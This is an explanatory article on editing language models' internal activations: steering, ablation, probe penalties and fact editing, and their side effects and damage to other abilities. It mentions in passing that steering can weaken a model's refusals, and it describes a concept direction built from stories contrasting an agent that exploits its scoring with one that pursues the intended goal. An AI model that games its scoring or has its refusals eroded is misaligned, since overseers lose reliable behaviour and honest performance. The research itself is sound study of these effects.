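# How editing a language model's internal representations affects its predictability, rationality and controllability

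## How a model's internal representations are edited

Representation editing techniques change what a language model does by altering the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. More familiar methods are prompting, which changes the input text, and fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new examples. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares fine-tuning to reshaping a landscape, prompting to choosing a different starting point on it, and representation editing to deflecting something already moving across it. Researchers have used such edits to make models more truthful, to raise or lower their sycophancy (insincere flattery of the user), and to control whether they refuse harmful requests. Representation editing is attractive because it might change one trait and leave the rest of the model alone. How often it does so depends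 on how models store concepts.

### From text to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It looks up each token in a table to get a list of numbers, with hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The list then passes through a stack of layers; OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

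The list of numbers for one token at one layer is an activation. Layers add to it and do not replace it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum, leaving out a rescaling operation:

next activation = current activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it, which makes editing possible. If a developer adds their own numbers at layer 16, layer 17 receives the total, with no separate record of which part the developer added.

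### Concepts as directions

A list of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness corresponds to a direction in that space, and the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. Researchers can measure this strength with a dot product, which means multiplying the activation and the direction number by number and adding up the products. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from activations, using either a dot product or a more elaborate method.

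The usual way to find a direction is to run the model on texts that show the concept and texts that do not, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = average activation with the concept − average activation without it

Subtracting the activations for one set of texts from those for another cancels out whatever the two sets have in common. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated this method for character traits. Its pipeline takes a trait's name and description and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours. The persona vector is the difference in activations between the two kinds of response.

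Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, applied the recipe to 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. For each pair, a language model wrote a thousand stories per side from a shared setup, so that ideally only the concept differed. One pair contrasted an agent that works towards the intended objective with an agent that exploits the scoring. Contrasting the same concept with a different opposite can yield a different direction. With only eight stories per side, the directions sorted unseen stories well, but two directions computed from separate batches of eight had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47 (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). With 128 stories per side, the cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. A direction can therefore pass a detection test while it is still a rough estimate, and steering with it adds the error to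 the model's representations along with the concept.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a version of this recipe on Anthropic's commercial model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They computed a direction for each of 171 emotion words by subtracting the average activation across all the emotions from the average for that emotion. Directions can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary.

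The claim that a concept is a direction is only approximately true. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that such a claim has a definite meaning only for a particular model, location within it, definition of the concept and set of test data. The approximation also appears to fit some behaviours better than others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) studied 36 sets of questions about a chat model's behaviour and personality, and found that edits worked more reliably when the individual differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions. If those directions varied widely, the average difference was a poor approximation of whatever representation the model was using.

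### Steering and ablation in two dimensions

Write h for an activation and v for a direction scaled to length 1. The two basic edits, in the form that *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) applies to a direction for refusing requests, are:

steering: h′ = h + αv

ablation: h′ = h − (h·v)v

Steering adds a fixed amount α of the direction, or subtracts it if α is negative. Ablation subtracts however much of the direction is present, which is h·v.

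As a simplified example, let the activation be the two-dimensional vector h = (2, 1) and let the trait's direction be v = (0.6, 0.8). The trait reading is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. Suppose that later layers also read an unrelated concept along the direction (1, 0). The reading for that concept is the first number of the activation, which is 2.

| | Activation | Trait reading | Second concept's reading |
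|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | (2, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Ablation | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Steering by +1 | (2.6, 1.8) | 3.0 | 2.6 |

Both edits do to the trait exactly what the developer wanted. Both also move the second concept, at which nobody aimed.

This happens because the two directions overlap, with a dot product of 0.6. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define the unintended change along any other direction f as f·(h′ − h). Substituting each edit's formula for h′ gives α(v·f) for steering, here 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and −(h·v)(v·f) for ablation, here −2 × 0.6 = −1.2. Steering therefore shifts the second concept by 0.6 whatever the text is about, even if the trait was absent. Ablation shifts it in proportion to how much of the trait it removes, so an activation with a trait reading of zero is unchanged.

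A developer who knew about the second concept could avoid changing it by adding (0, 1.25) instead, which also raises the trait reading by 1 but leaves the second concept at 2. This requires a longer push and protects only the concepts that somebody has thought to list. The number of concepts that can be fully separated is also limited, because a space of n dimensions has at most n directions that are all perpendicular to one another. As Zhang and colleagues explain, networks represent more features than they have neurons by giving them *nearly* perpendicular directions, an arrangement known as superposition. Some overlap between concepts is therefore normal in a language model.

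The push in the example is realistic in size, if on the strong side. The activation (2, 1) has a length of about 2.24, so steering by 1 adds a vector 45% as long. Scherbakov and colleagues tried pushes of 10%, 25% and 50% of the typical activation length at the steered layer. Besides the strength, a developer also has to choose the layer and which tokens to edit, so two people who both "steer towards honesty" may be making rather different edits. Scherbakov and colleagues steered only the tokens of the model's answer, while Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered those of the prompt as well.

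The example leaves out everything that happens after the edited layer. Later layers transform the change nonlinearly, and behaviour depends on the result. When Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behaviour affected 67 behaviours in three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters, the cosine between directions accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and the best refinement of it for 23%. Overlap between directions is a good reason to expect side effects, but it doesn't reliably predict which ones will appear.

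### Four places to intervene

An operator can apply steering and ablation while the model is running, without changing its weights, which are the numbers set during training and kept between conversations. The operator can also switch the edit off between two answers.

Developers can also make the same edits during fine-tuning and stop when training ends. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) compare two uses of a persona vector: subtracting it while the original model generates text, and adding it during fine-tuning, then removing it before evaluation. The second use, called "preventative steering", adds the direction of an unwanted trait. The idea is that the vector already supplies the trait that the training data would otherwise teach, so the weights don't need to learn it. A related method, concept ablation fine-tuning, removes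 a concept's direction from the activations while the model trains. With either method, the deployed model's weights are permanently changed, and it has no added vector that developers could switch off.

An edit can act on the training objective instead. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to raise a score called the reward. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes subtracting a probe's reading s of an unwanted concept from the ordinary reward r, which gives r′ = r − λs, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This changes the activations indirectly, because training adjusts the weights until the model produces activations and text that score better. A probe can also supply the reward itself, as in *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which uses this method to reduce made-up claims. Bhalla and colleagues see probe penalties,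 steering during training and inoculation prompting as versions of one operation, which removes the incentive to learn the concept. In inoculation prompting, the developer asks for the bad behaviour in the prompt during training and drops the prompt afterwards.

The last kind of edit changes the weights to alter one stored fact. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes such a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for instance Beyoncé, latest album, *Cowboy Carter*. The developer adjusts the weights until the model completes "Beyoncé's latest album is" with the new object. The edit targets this single output and doesn't use a direction for a trait. Developers hope that everything that follows from the fact will change too.

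### Predictability, rationality and controllability

An edit's predictability is how well someone can anticipate its effects, harmful or not, in new settings before using it there. This definition follows *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which treats the predictability of AI as the extent to which people can anticipate the key indicators of whether it works as it should.

Rationality, in the narrow sense that matters for edited models, is coherence, which means that beliefs fit together and follow the evidence, and that choices fit consistent preferences. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) give the simplest example of incoherent belief, which is believing both that Paris is in France and that it is not. An equivalent for choices would be preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Hofweber and colleagues argue that some models, particularly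 those that have only learned to predict text, have no beliefs in the full sense, and that norms of coherence do not apply to them. Experimenters can check whether a model's answers contradict one another without settling whether it has beliefs.

Controllability is how reliably an operator can produce the intended change, by the intended amount, and still change the model later. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) split the error in a requested change into miscalibration, which is too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes the user did not request. In the two-dimensional example, a developer wanted the trait reading to go from 2 to 3 and it did, so miscalibration is zero. The second concept also moved by 0.6. Chang and colleagues measure side effects as the share of the total movement that is off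 target, which is about 0.51 for this edit. When they used only prompts to have models rewrite texts, for example to be more formal or easier to read, the best of their Llama models had a median side-effect score of 0.718. Since prompting also causes unrequested changes, an edit to activations should be compared with prompting rather than with a perfect edit.

An edited model can be predictable and controllable without being rational. Suppose a company moves its head office from Leeds to Bristol and edits that fact in its customer-service model. The model will always answer Bristol when asked where the head office is, but when asked which county it is in or how to get there by train, it will still answer as if the office were in Leeds. The engineers have made hundreds of such edits, so they can predict all of these answers, and they can reverse the edit whenever they like. But the model's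 beliefs, if it has any, are inconsistent, because they place the office in both cities.

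## What steering changes besides its target, and whether this can be forecast

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) examined the side effects of steering Claude 3 Sonnet, one of the company's commercial models at the time. Researchers took 29 directions related to social bias and political views from a sparse autoencoder, steered with each one over a range of strengths, and tested the model's general knowledge, social biases and political answers. General knowledge held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 on the study's scale but dropped sharply outside that range. Within the range, steering often did what the direction's label suggested. Strengthening a direction for anti-abortion views made anti-abortion answers 50 percentage points more common. It also made anti-immigration answers 21.6 points more common, while the direction labelled for immigration changed them by only 3.9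 points. Steering with a direction active in discussions of gender bias raised the model's age bias score by 13%.

The researchers had labelled each direction according to the texts in which it was active, but those texts did not reliably predict the effect of adding the direction. They studied only 29 directions out of millions and ran only a few tests, so they could show that unexpected effects occur, but not how common they are or whether they follow a pattern.

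### Measuring every behaviour against every other

Ong and colleagues took on that larger task with 67 behaviours and three open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B (the last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters). The behaviours include using analogies, writing tests for code, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. The result for each model is a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. Each entry gives the change in the column's behaviour when a developer steers the row's behaviour. The procedure has five steps:

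1. Compute a direction for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, where one prompt calls for the behaviour and the other discourages it. Keep the direction only if steering with it reliably changes its own behaviour. This left 52 directions on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. The other behaviours stayed in the table as columns.
2. For each direction, find the widest range of strengths at which the model still writes coherent text.
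3. Pick five evenly spaced strengths in that range and generate four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts cover six situations, including coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour such as refusing can only change when there is something to refuse.
4. Have a separate model, Gemma-4-31B, score every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4.
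5. For each prompt and each pair of behaviours, fit a straight line to the scores as the strength increases. Average the slopes over the prompts and multiply by the width of the range.

If α is the steering strength, ᾱ its average and s the judge's score, the slope for one prompt is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the scores for giving examples are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The numerator is 1.0 and the denominator is 10, so the slope is 0.1. The strengths span 4, so the entry is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, the total change in score from the lowest strength to the highest.

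Some entries will differ from zero by chance. Each model had more than 3,000 pairs to test, so the usual 5% threshold could produce over 150 false findings. Ong and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which tightens the threshold so that false findings should make up no more than about 5% of the effects reported. They treated entries that failed this test as zero. The whole procedure required about 128,000 answers per model.

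### How common side effects are

Between 33% and 50% of the pairs passed the test, depending on the model, which amounts to about 22 side effects per steered behaviour on Gemma-3-4B and 32 or 33 on the other two models. Most were modest, with a median change of 0.20 to 0.25 points in the judge's score. Side effects above half a point made up 7% of the total on the smallest model and 22 to 23% on the others. In a small control experiment, random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength moved scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations is not enough by itself to produce effects of this size.

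Some steering targets caused more side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9. The largest side effect on that model was a 1.09-point rise in initiative, which came from steering it to explain its policies clearly when it declines a request.

Many of these effects share a cause. Each row of the matrix is a profile of side effects, and a single profile, scaled up or down and sometimes reversed, accounts for about 64% of the variance on all three models. At one end, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds its explanations up in stages, while at the other it gives short, punchy, minimal answers. A developer can therefore guess a fair number of side effects from whether an edit will make the model elaborate more or less.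 Answer length alone accounts for at most 19% of the variance. The judge's scoring tendencies don't explain the pattern either, because the strongest pattern in the scores for unsteered answers accounts for only 9 to 10%.

However, the 64% figure gives most weight to the largest effects. Between 43% and 50% of the individual side effects are due more to other factors than to this shared pattern. The pattern is especially unreliable for safety behaviours. Strictness in refusing followed it closely on Qwen, but detection of harmful intent hardly followed it on the Gemma models.

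Some side effects may reflect real connections between concepts. Braun gives the example of sentiment and toxicity, which are hard to separate because toxic text is usually negative. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar case, in which models steered along one of two axes of cultural values also moved 0.72 to 0.81 times as far along the other. But the two axes are also correlated across countries in the World Values Survey, at 0.474. A model that moved along only one axis might be easier to control but worse at imitating how human values vary.

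Connections of this kind don't explain most of the cross-effect matrix. Ong and colleagues identified pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers, so more of one should mean less of the other. These pairs were no more common among the side effects than among all the pairs tested.

### Why similar directions are a poor guide

The similarity between two steering directions is a limited guide to their side effects, because the effects of each on the other's target often differ. Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness makes it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty makes it less thorough. Among the pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like this. The reversals are very unlikely to be noise. When Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts into halves, both signs stayed the same across the halves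 for 95 to 100% of these pairs.

Cosine similarity can't capture a difference between A's effect on B and B's effect on A, because it is the same in both directions. Suppose that steering A changes B by +0.3 and steering B changes A by −0.2. A forecast based only on the cosine must give the same answer for both. The best compromise is +0.05, which is off by 0.25 in each case and has the wrong sign for B's effect on A. Every symmetric measure of similarity has the same limitation.

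On behaviours left out of the fitting, cosine similarity accounted for 19% of the variation in side effects on Qwen, 6% on the smaller Gemma model and 1% on the larger one. Asymmetry is only part of the reason. Differences between the effect of steering one behaviour on another and the reverse effect make up 35 to 41% of the total squared effects in the matrix. No symmetric measure could capture that share, but cosine similarity captured much less than the remainder. A likely reason is that it ignores what later layers do with the edit.

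Geometry can still help forecast side effects. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2026) studied refusal, sycophancy and attempts to get round refusals in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, representing each behaviour by a small set of directions instead of one. It too found asymmetric side effects, but they tended to be larger when the two behaviours' sets overlapped more, and when the steered behaviour lay close to the directions that encode the model's final decision, such as whether to comply. Unlike overlap, this closeness can differ depending on which of the two behaviours is steered, so it could help explain the asymmetry. Both measurements relate to the size of a side effect, but a developer also needs to know whether the other behaviour will increase or decrease.

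Forecasting side effects matters most for safety, because steering for a harmless purpose can weaken a model's refusals. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, largely removed this effect by taking one learned component out of the steering direction. They cite earlier work in which similarity to the refusal direction predicted how much safety suffered, but Ong and colleagues found no such positive correlation on any of their three models. The results may differ because Ong and colleagues used borderline requests and did not test resistance to deliberate attacks. Until someone resolves this disagreement, a low cosine similarity to the refusal direction is weak evidence that an edit is safe.

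### Forecasting side effects from ordinary text

Ong and colleagues' alternative is to estimate what the later layers will do to an edit. It needs no steering at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary answers from each model, recorded the activations at the layer they planned to steer and at another layer four or five layers later, and had the judge score the answers. From these data they fitted two things:

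- A probe for each behaviour, which predicts the behaviour's score from the activation at the later layer. Write r for the probe's direction.
- A propagation map W, which predicts the activation at the later layer from the activation at the earlier one. It is a linear approximation of everything the model does in between.

To forecast the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, they pass i's steering direction through the map and take the dot product with j's probe:

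forecast effect of i on j = (Wvᵢ)·rⱼ

The forecast uses a steering direction for the steered behaviour and a probe for the measured one, so swapping the two behaviours changes the calculation. Suppose the map turns two perpendicular steering directions, v_A = (1, 0) and v_B = (0, 1), into (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and the probes are r_A = (1, 0) and r_B = (0, 1). The forecast effect of steering A on B is then +0.5, and that of steering B on A is −0.5. The cosine between the two steering directions is zero, which would suggest no effect either way.

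To test the forecasts, the researchers hid the measured side effects of one behaviour at a time and predicted them. They included only the 37 to 46 behaviours, out of 67, that the probes could detect reliably. Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction of change right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

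| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction correct, propagation forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |
| Direction correct, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Share of the largest real effects that the forecast flagged | 19% | 23% | 18% |
| Direction correct on those large effects | 90% | 97% | 91% |

Much of the propagation forecast's apparent advantage disappears in the second row, where cosine similarity could also flag its own top tenth of pairs. Cosine similarity was then right about the direction almost as often, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the models. The propagation forecast is better than cosine similarity at ranking all of a steered behaviour's side effects, from the strongest increase to the strongest decrease. For a newly steered behaviour, its rank correlation with the measured list was 0.35 to 0.39, against 0.14 to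 0.28 for cosine similarity (1 would mean identical order). Because of measurement noise, even a perfect forecast would reach only 0.83 to 0.91.

The third row matters more to someone checking an edit before deployment. The forecast misses about four in five large effects, though it is very accurate about the ones it catches. Flagging half of all pairs instead of a tenth catches 62 to 69% of the large effects, and the forecast gets the direction right for 85 to 88% of those. But that list is so long that the developer might as well test every pair on it.

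The method also doesn't predict the size of side effects well. Size depends mostly on which behaviour is being affected, since some behaviours move easily whatever the edit. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other edits found the largest effects more often than the forecast did. That ranking requires a matrix of side effects that somebody has already measured, and copying from such a matrix works even better. Using cosine similarity to find the most similar direction in the matrix, then copying its side effects, gave rank correlations of 0.47 to 0.52 for new behaviours. Cosine similarity therefore seems to be better for finding an edit with comparable side effects than for predicting how two behaviours will affect each other.

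Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced the map's estimate of the activation change caused by steering with the actual change, the rank correlation for newly steered behaviours fell slightly on two models and rose only from 0.39 to 0.45 on the third. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects, the correlation for new behaviours rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The later activations therefore contain the information needed for a much better forecast, but probes trained on ordinary text don't fully extract it.

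All of these results rely on an AI judge. A second judge from a different model family agreed closely with it, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers both scored. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, agreement with the judge reached the preset standard for only four behaviours.

### Whether prompting does less damage

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with its alternatives. It tests 23 methods on the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an older family of open models. Nineteen methods edit activations, two use prompting and two use fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model's answers express concepts drawn from a list of 500.

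Yang and colleagues' evaluation suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics. One measures the target effect, with a language model scoring from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects, including changes in fluency, relevance to the user's question, mathematics, general knowledge, social bias and refusals. The last three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data. To summarise the side effects, they divide the loss on each of the eleven metrics by that metric's range and average the results, counting improvements as negative losses. A result of 0.10 means an average loss of 10% of a metric's range.

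No activation method achieved a stronger target effect than prompting without also having larger side effects, on either model. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a short instruction for each concept, and the researchers put it before the user's question. The strongest activation method on the larger model, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of such an instruction and adjusts its strength from token to token. It raised the target score by 1.30 points and had an average side effect of 0.12.

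An average over eleven metrics depends on each metric's weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method beat prompting on both target effect and side effects. That share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when a few metrics carried most of the weight. A developer who cares about only one or two abilities might therefore find a steering method that does better than prompting.

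This result does not show that prompting is best overall. A-PSR produces a stronger target effect than the prompt, though with side effects, and developers can gradually adjust the strength of most activation methods. Some weak edits also improved the model's general knowledge score, and reversing their direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. The task also suits prompting, because the model has to bring a concept into its answer whether or not it fits the question, and a model trained to follow instructions can be told to do that. The comparison did not test prompting against steering for a trait that a model has been trained not to show.

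The type of steering also makes a large difference. Methods that learn their edit by training on examples generally had a better balance between target gains and side effects than methods that compute it directly from activations. One of the direct methods is the plain difference of averages, which was used for the cross-effect matrix. In English tests on the larger model, this method raised the target score by 0.46 points and lowered relevance by 0.38, while prompting raised the target score by 1.08 and lowered relevance by 0.04.

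### When the language or the model changes

Developers usually test an edit on one kind of input and use it on others. Yang and colleagues imitated this by choosing each method's strength in English and then giving the same requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each steered model with the unsteered model in the same language, so that a general weakness in Korean, for example, would not count as a side effect.

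The table gives the smaller model's results in English, followed by the average for the other languages. HyperSteer uses a separate network to produce a steering vector from a description of the concept, and FLAS uses such a network to move the activation in several small steps.

| Method | Gain in target score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
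| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 |
| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 |

Most methods kept their target effect in languages other than English, but their side effects grew. Of the 13 methods with a large enough effect in English to compare, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. On the larger model, 14 of 15 reduced relevance more and 10 reduced fluency more. With HyperSteer and the difference of averages, the side effects on the smaller model more than doubled while the target effect barely changed. FLAS was the clearest exception, losing more than half of its target effect.

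The target effect is the easiest thing for a developer to check in a new setting, but here it would have given no warning. Goyal and Daumé (2026) reach a similar conclusion about safety in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. They argue that the usual tests, which check whether an edit changes its target and leaves other properties alone, can make an unreliable method look reliable unless someone repeats them under changed conditions.

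The same edit can also act differently on another version of the model. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce social stereotypes by steering both pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, but in the fine-tuned ones it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. The difference was not visible in overall scores. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning concentrates activations in fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours overlap more and steering becomes less precise. This remains a hypothesis, and the experiments covered only social bias. Nearly all models that people use as assistants have been fine-tuned, so a clean result on a pretrained model is weak evidence of how the same edit will behave in a product.

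## Why edits damage other abilities

Steering can make a model worse at tasks unrelated to the behaviour it targets, such as answering questions about medical genetics. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) argue that for weak edits, the benefit should grow in proportion to the edit's strength and the damage in proportion to the square of its strength. Doubling a weak edit would then double the benefit but quadruple the damage.

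### How the benefit grows

To compute token probabilities, a model first gives each token a score, the dot product of the model's last activation with a vector specific to that token. Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. If steering raises one token's score by 1 and leaves another's unchanged, the ratio of the first token's probability to the second's grows by a factor of about 2.7.

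Wolf and colleagues measure behaviour as B, the probability of a good answer minus the probability of a bad one. A model with B = −0.5 gives good answers 25% of the time and bad ones 75% of the time. Their first theorem gives a minimum for B at steering strength r:

B(r) ≥ tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀)

- B₀ is the behaviour without steering.
- λ is the size of the change in the last activation per unit of steering strength.
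- Δ is the margin. When the last activation moves by one unit in the direction of the edit, every good answer's score rises by at least Δ more than any bad answer's.
- tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse.

The proof assumes that the edit separates good answers from bad ones, so that Δ is positive. The ratio of bad to good answers, which is 3 to 1 in the example, then shrinks exponentially as r increases, and B approaches 1. Rewriting B in terms of this ratio produces the tanh curve. (The proof in the paper's appendix arrives at Δλ/2 where the theorem has Δλ. This changes the scale of r but not the shape of the curve.)

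Near r = 0 the curve is almost straight:

minimum B ≈ B₀ + Δλ(1 − B₀²)r

With B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 1, the minimum initially rises by 0.75 per unit of steering strength. If the model almost never gives a good answer, say B₀ = −0.99, the initial slope is only 0.02. An operator increasing the strength might then see almost no change at first, followed by a rapid one. Combining steering with prompting can also produce sudden shifts.

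### Why the damage starts slowly

When a question is unrelated to the edit, there is no reason to expect the edit to favour either the correct answer or the wrong ones. Wolf and colleagues therefore treat its effect on the answers' scores as random noise, which raises some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others.

Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 90% and two wrong answers have 5% each. An edit raises one wrong answer's score by 1 and lowers the other's by 1. Their weights change from 5 and 5 to 13.6 and 1.8, which add up to 15.4 instead of 10, and the correct answer's share falls to 85%. The two shifts don't cancel out because weights depend exponentially on scores, so raising a score adds more weight than lowering it by the same amount removes. If the shifts are only 0.1, the weights add up to 10.05, so shifts a tenth as large do about a hundredth of the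 damage.

The second theorem gives a maximum for P, the probability of the correct answer:

P(r) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) · α(1 − ε)(1 + ½(λσβ)²r²)]

- P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering.
- ε is the probability of all the tokens outside the T most likely ones. The theorem makes no assumptions about these tokens.
- σ is the spread of the noise for a change of one unit in the last activation.
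- β depends on the question and measures how far the wrong answers move relative to the correct one, in units of σ.
- α depends on how evenly the edit divides the wrong answers' probability between those that gain and those that fall behind.

The maximum holds with probability 1 − 2/T. It can fail because all the wrong answers sometimes move the same way by chance. With α = 1 and ε = 0, the maximum is approximately P₀ − P₀(1 − P₀) · ½(λσβ)²r² near r = 0, so its drop below P₀ is proportional to r².

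The table combines the two theorems. For behaviour, it uses B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 1. For accuracy, it uses P₀ = 0.9, α = 1, ε = 0 and a quadratic coefficient ½(λσβ)² of 0.5.

| Steering strength | Behaviour is at least | Accuracy is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.50 |

Raising the edit's strength from 0 to 1 improves the behaviour bound by 0.92 and lowers the accuracy bound by 0.04. Raising it from 2 to 4 improves the behaviour bound by only 0.10 and lowers the accuracy bound by 0.25.

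These are bounds with illustrative constants, so they don't forecast what any real model will do. Accuracy can be lower than its maximum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a weak edit does little damage. It doesn't prove that a weak edit does damage either, because when α is 0.5, the largest value the proof allows, the maximum in the example starts at 0.95 and drops below the original accuracy of 0.90 only at a strength of about 1.4. The firmest prediction is that very strong edits should reduce average accuracy on multiple-choice questions to the level of guessing.

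### How well the theory fits real models

Wolf and colleagues steered a pretrained Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters towards refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. They measured each behaviour on 100 prompts. They measured accuracy as the probability the model assigned to the correct answer in three subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

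Behaviour followed the S-shaped curve, while accuracy peaked near zero strength and fell on both sides, roughly like a parabola. The chat model's coding ability showed the same pattern. At a strength of 2.5, all the behaviours had changed from mostly unwanted to mostly wanted (or the reverse, for the chat model), and the loss of accuracy was still moderate.

The constants matched less well than the shapes. Fitting the behaviour curves gave values of Δλ between 0.5 and 3, but estimating it from the last layer's activations gave 0.1 to 0.4. For λσβ, the fitted values were 0.33 to 0.66 and the direct estimates were 0.1 to 0.4. Wolf and colleagues say the first gap arises because their direct estimate covers the whole range of strengths, while most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range. A developer could not have worked out how strongly to steer from the activations alone, and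 would still have had to try several strengths and measure the results.

The assumption of random noise fit the MMLU results reasonably well. The edit's effects on the ten most likely answers, relative to the correct one, were approximately normally distributed, with a spread proportional to the edit's strength. But the assumption doesn't hold for side effects in general, because much of what Ong and colleagues measured across 67 behaviours followed a single shared pattern, which random noise would not produce. The theory is therefore better suited to explaining effects on unrelated knowledge and skills than effects on the model's other behaviour.

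### Activations outside the normal range

Wolf and colleagues also assume that the last activation changes in proportion to the steering strength, which they confirmed only for weak edits. Strong edits can produce activations unlike any the model computes from ordinary text, and the later layers were not trained to handle these.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) call such activations divergent in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. They examined three kinds of edit that researchers use to study models: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping part of one activation into another. They compared edited and natural activations using the earth mover's distance, the least movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. In models of 7 to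 8 billion parameters, this distance was larger for all three kinds of edit than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

Even an edit that uses only natural values can produce a divergent activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). An edit that combines the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is about 1.41 from the centre.

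Divergence from the model's normal internal states is harmless if it doesn't affect what the later layers compute. Suppose two readings are normally either both 3 or both 1, and the later layers only use whether the first is positive. Changing only the first from 3 to 1 creates a combination that the model never produces by itself, but the output stays the same because the first reading is still positive.

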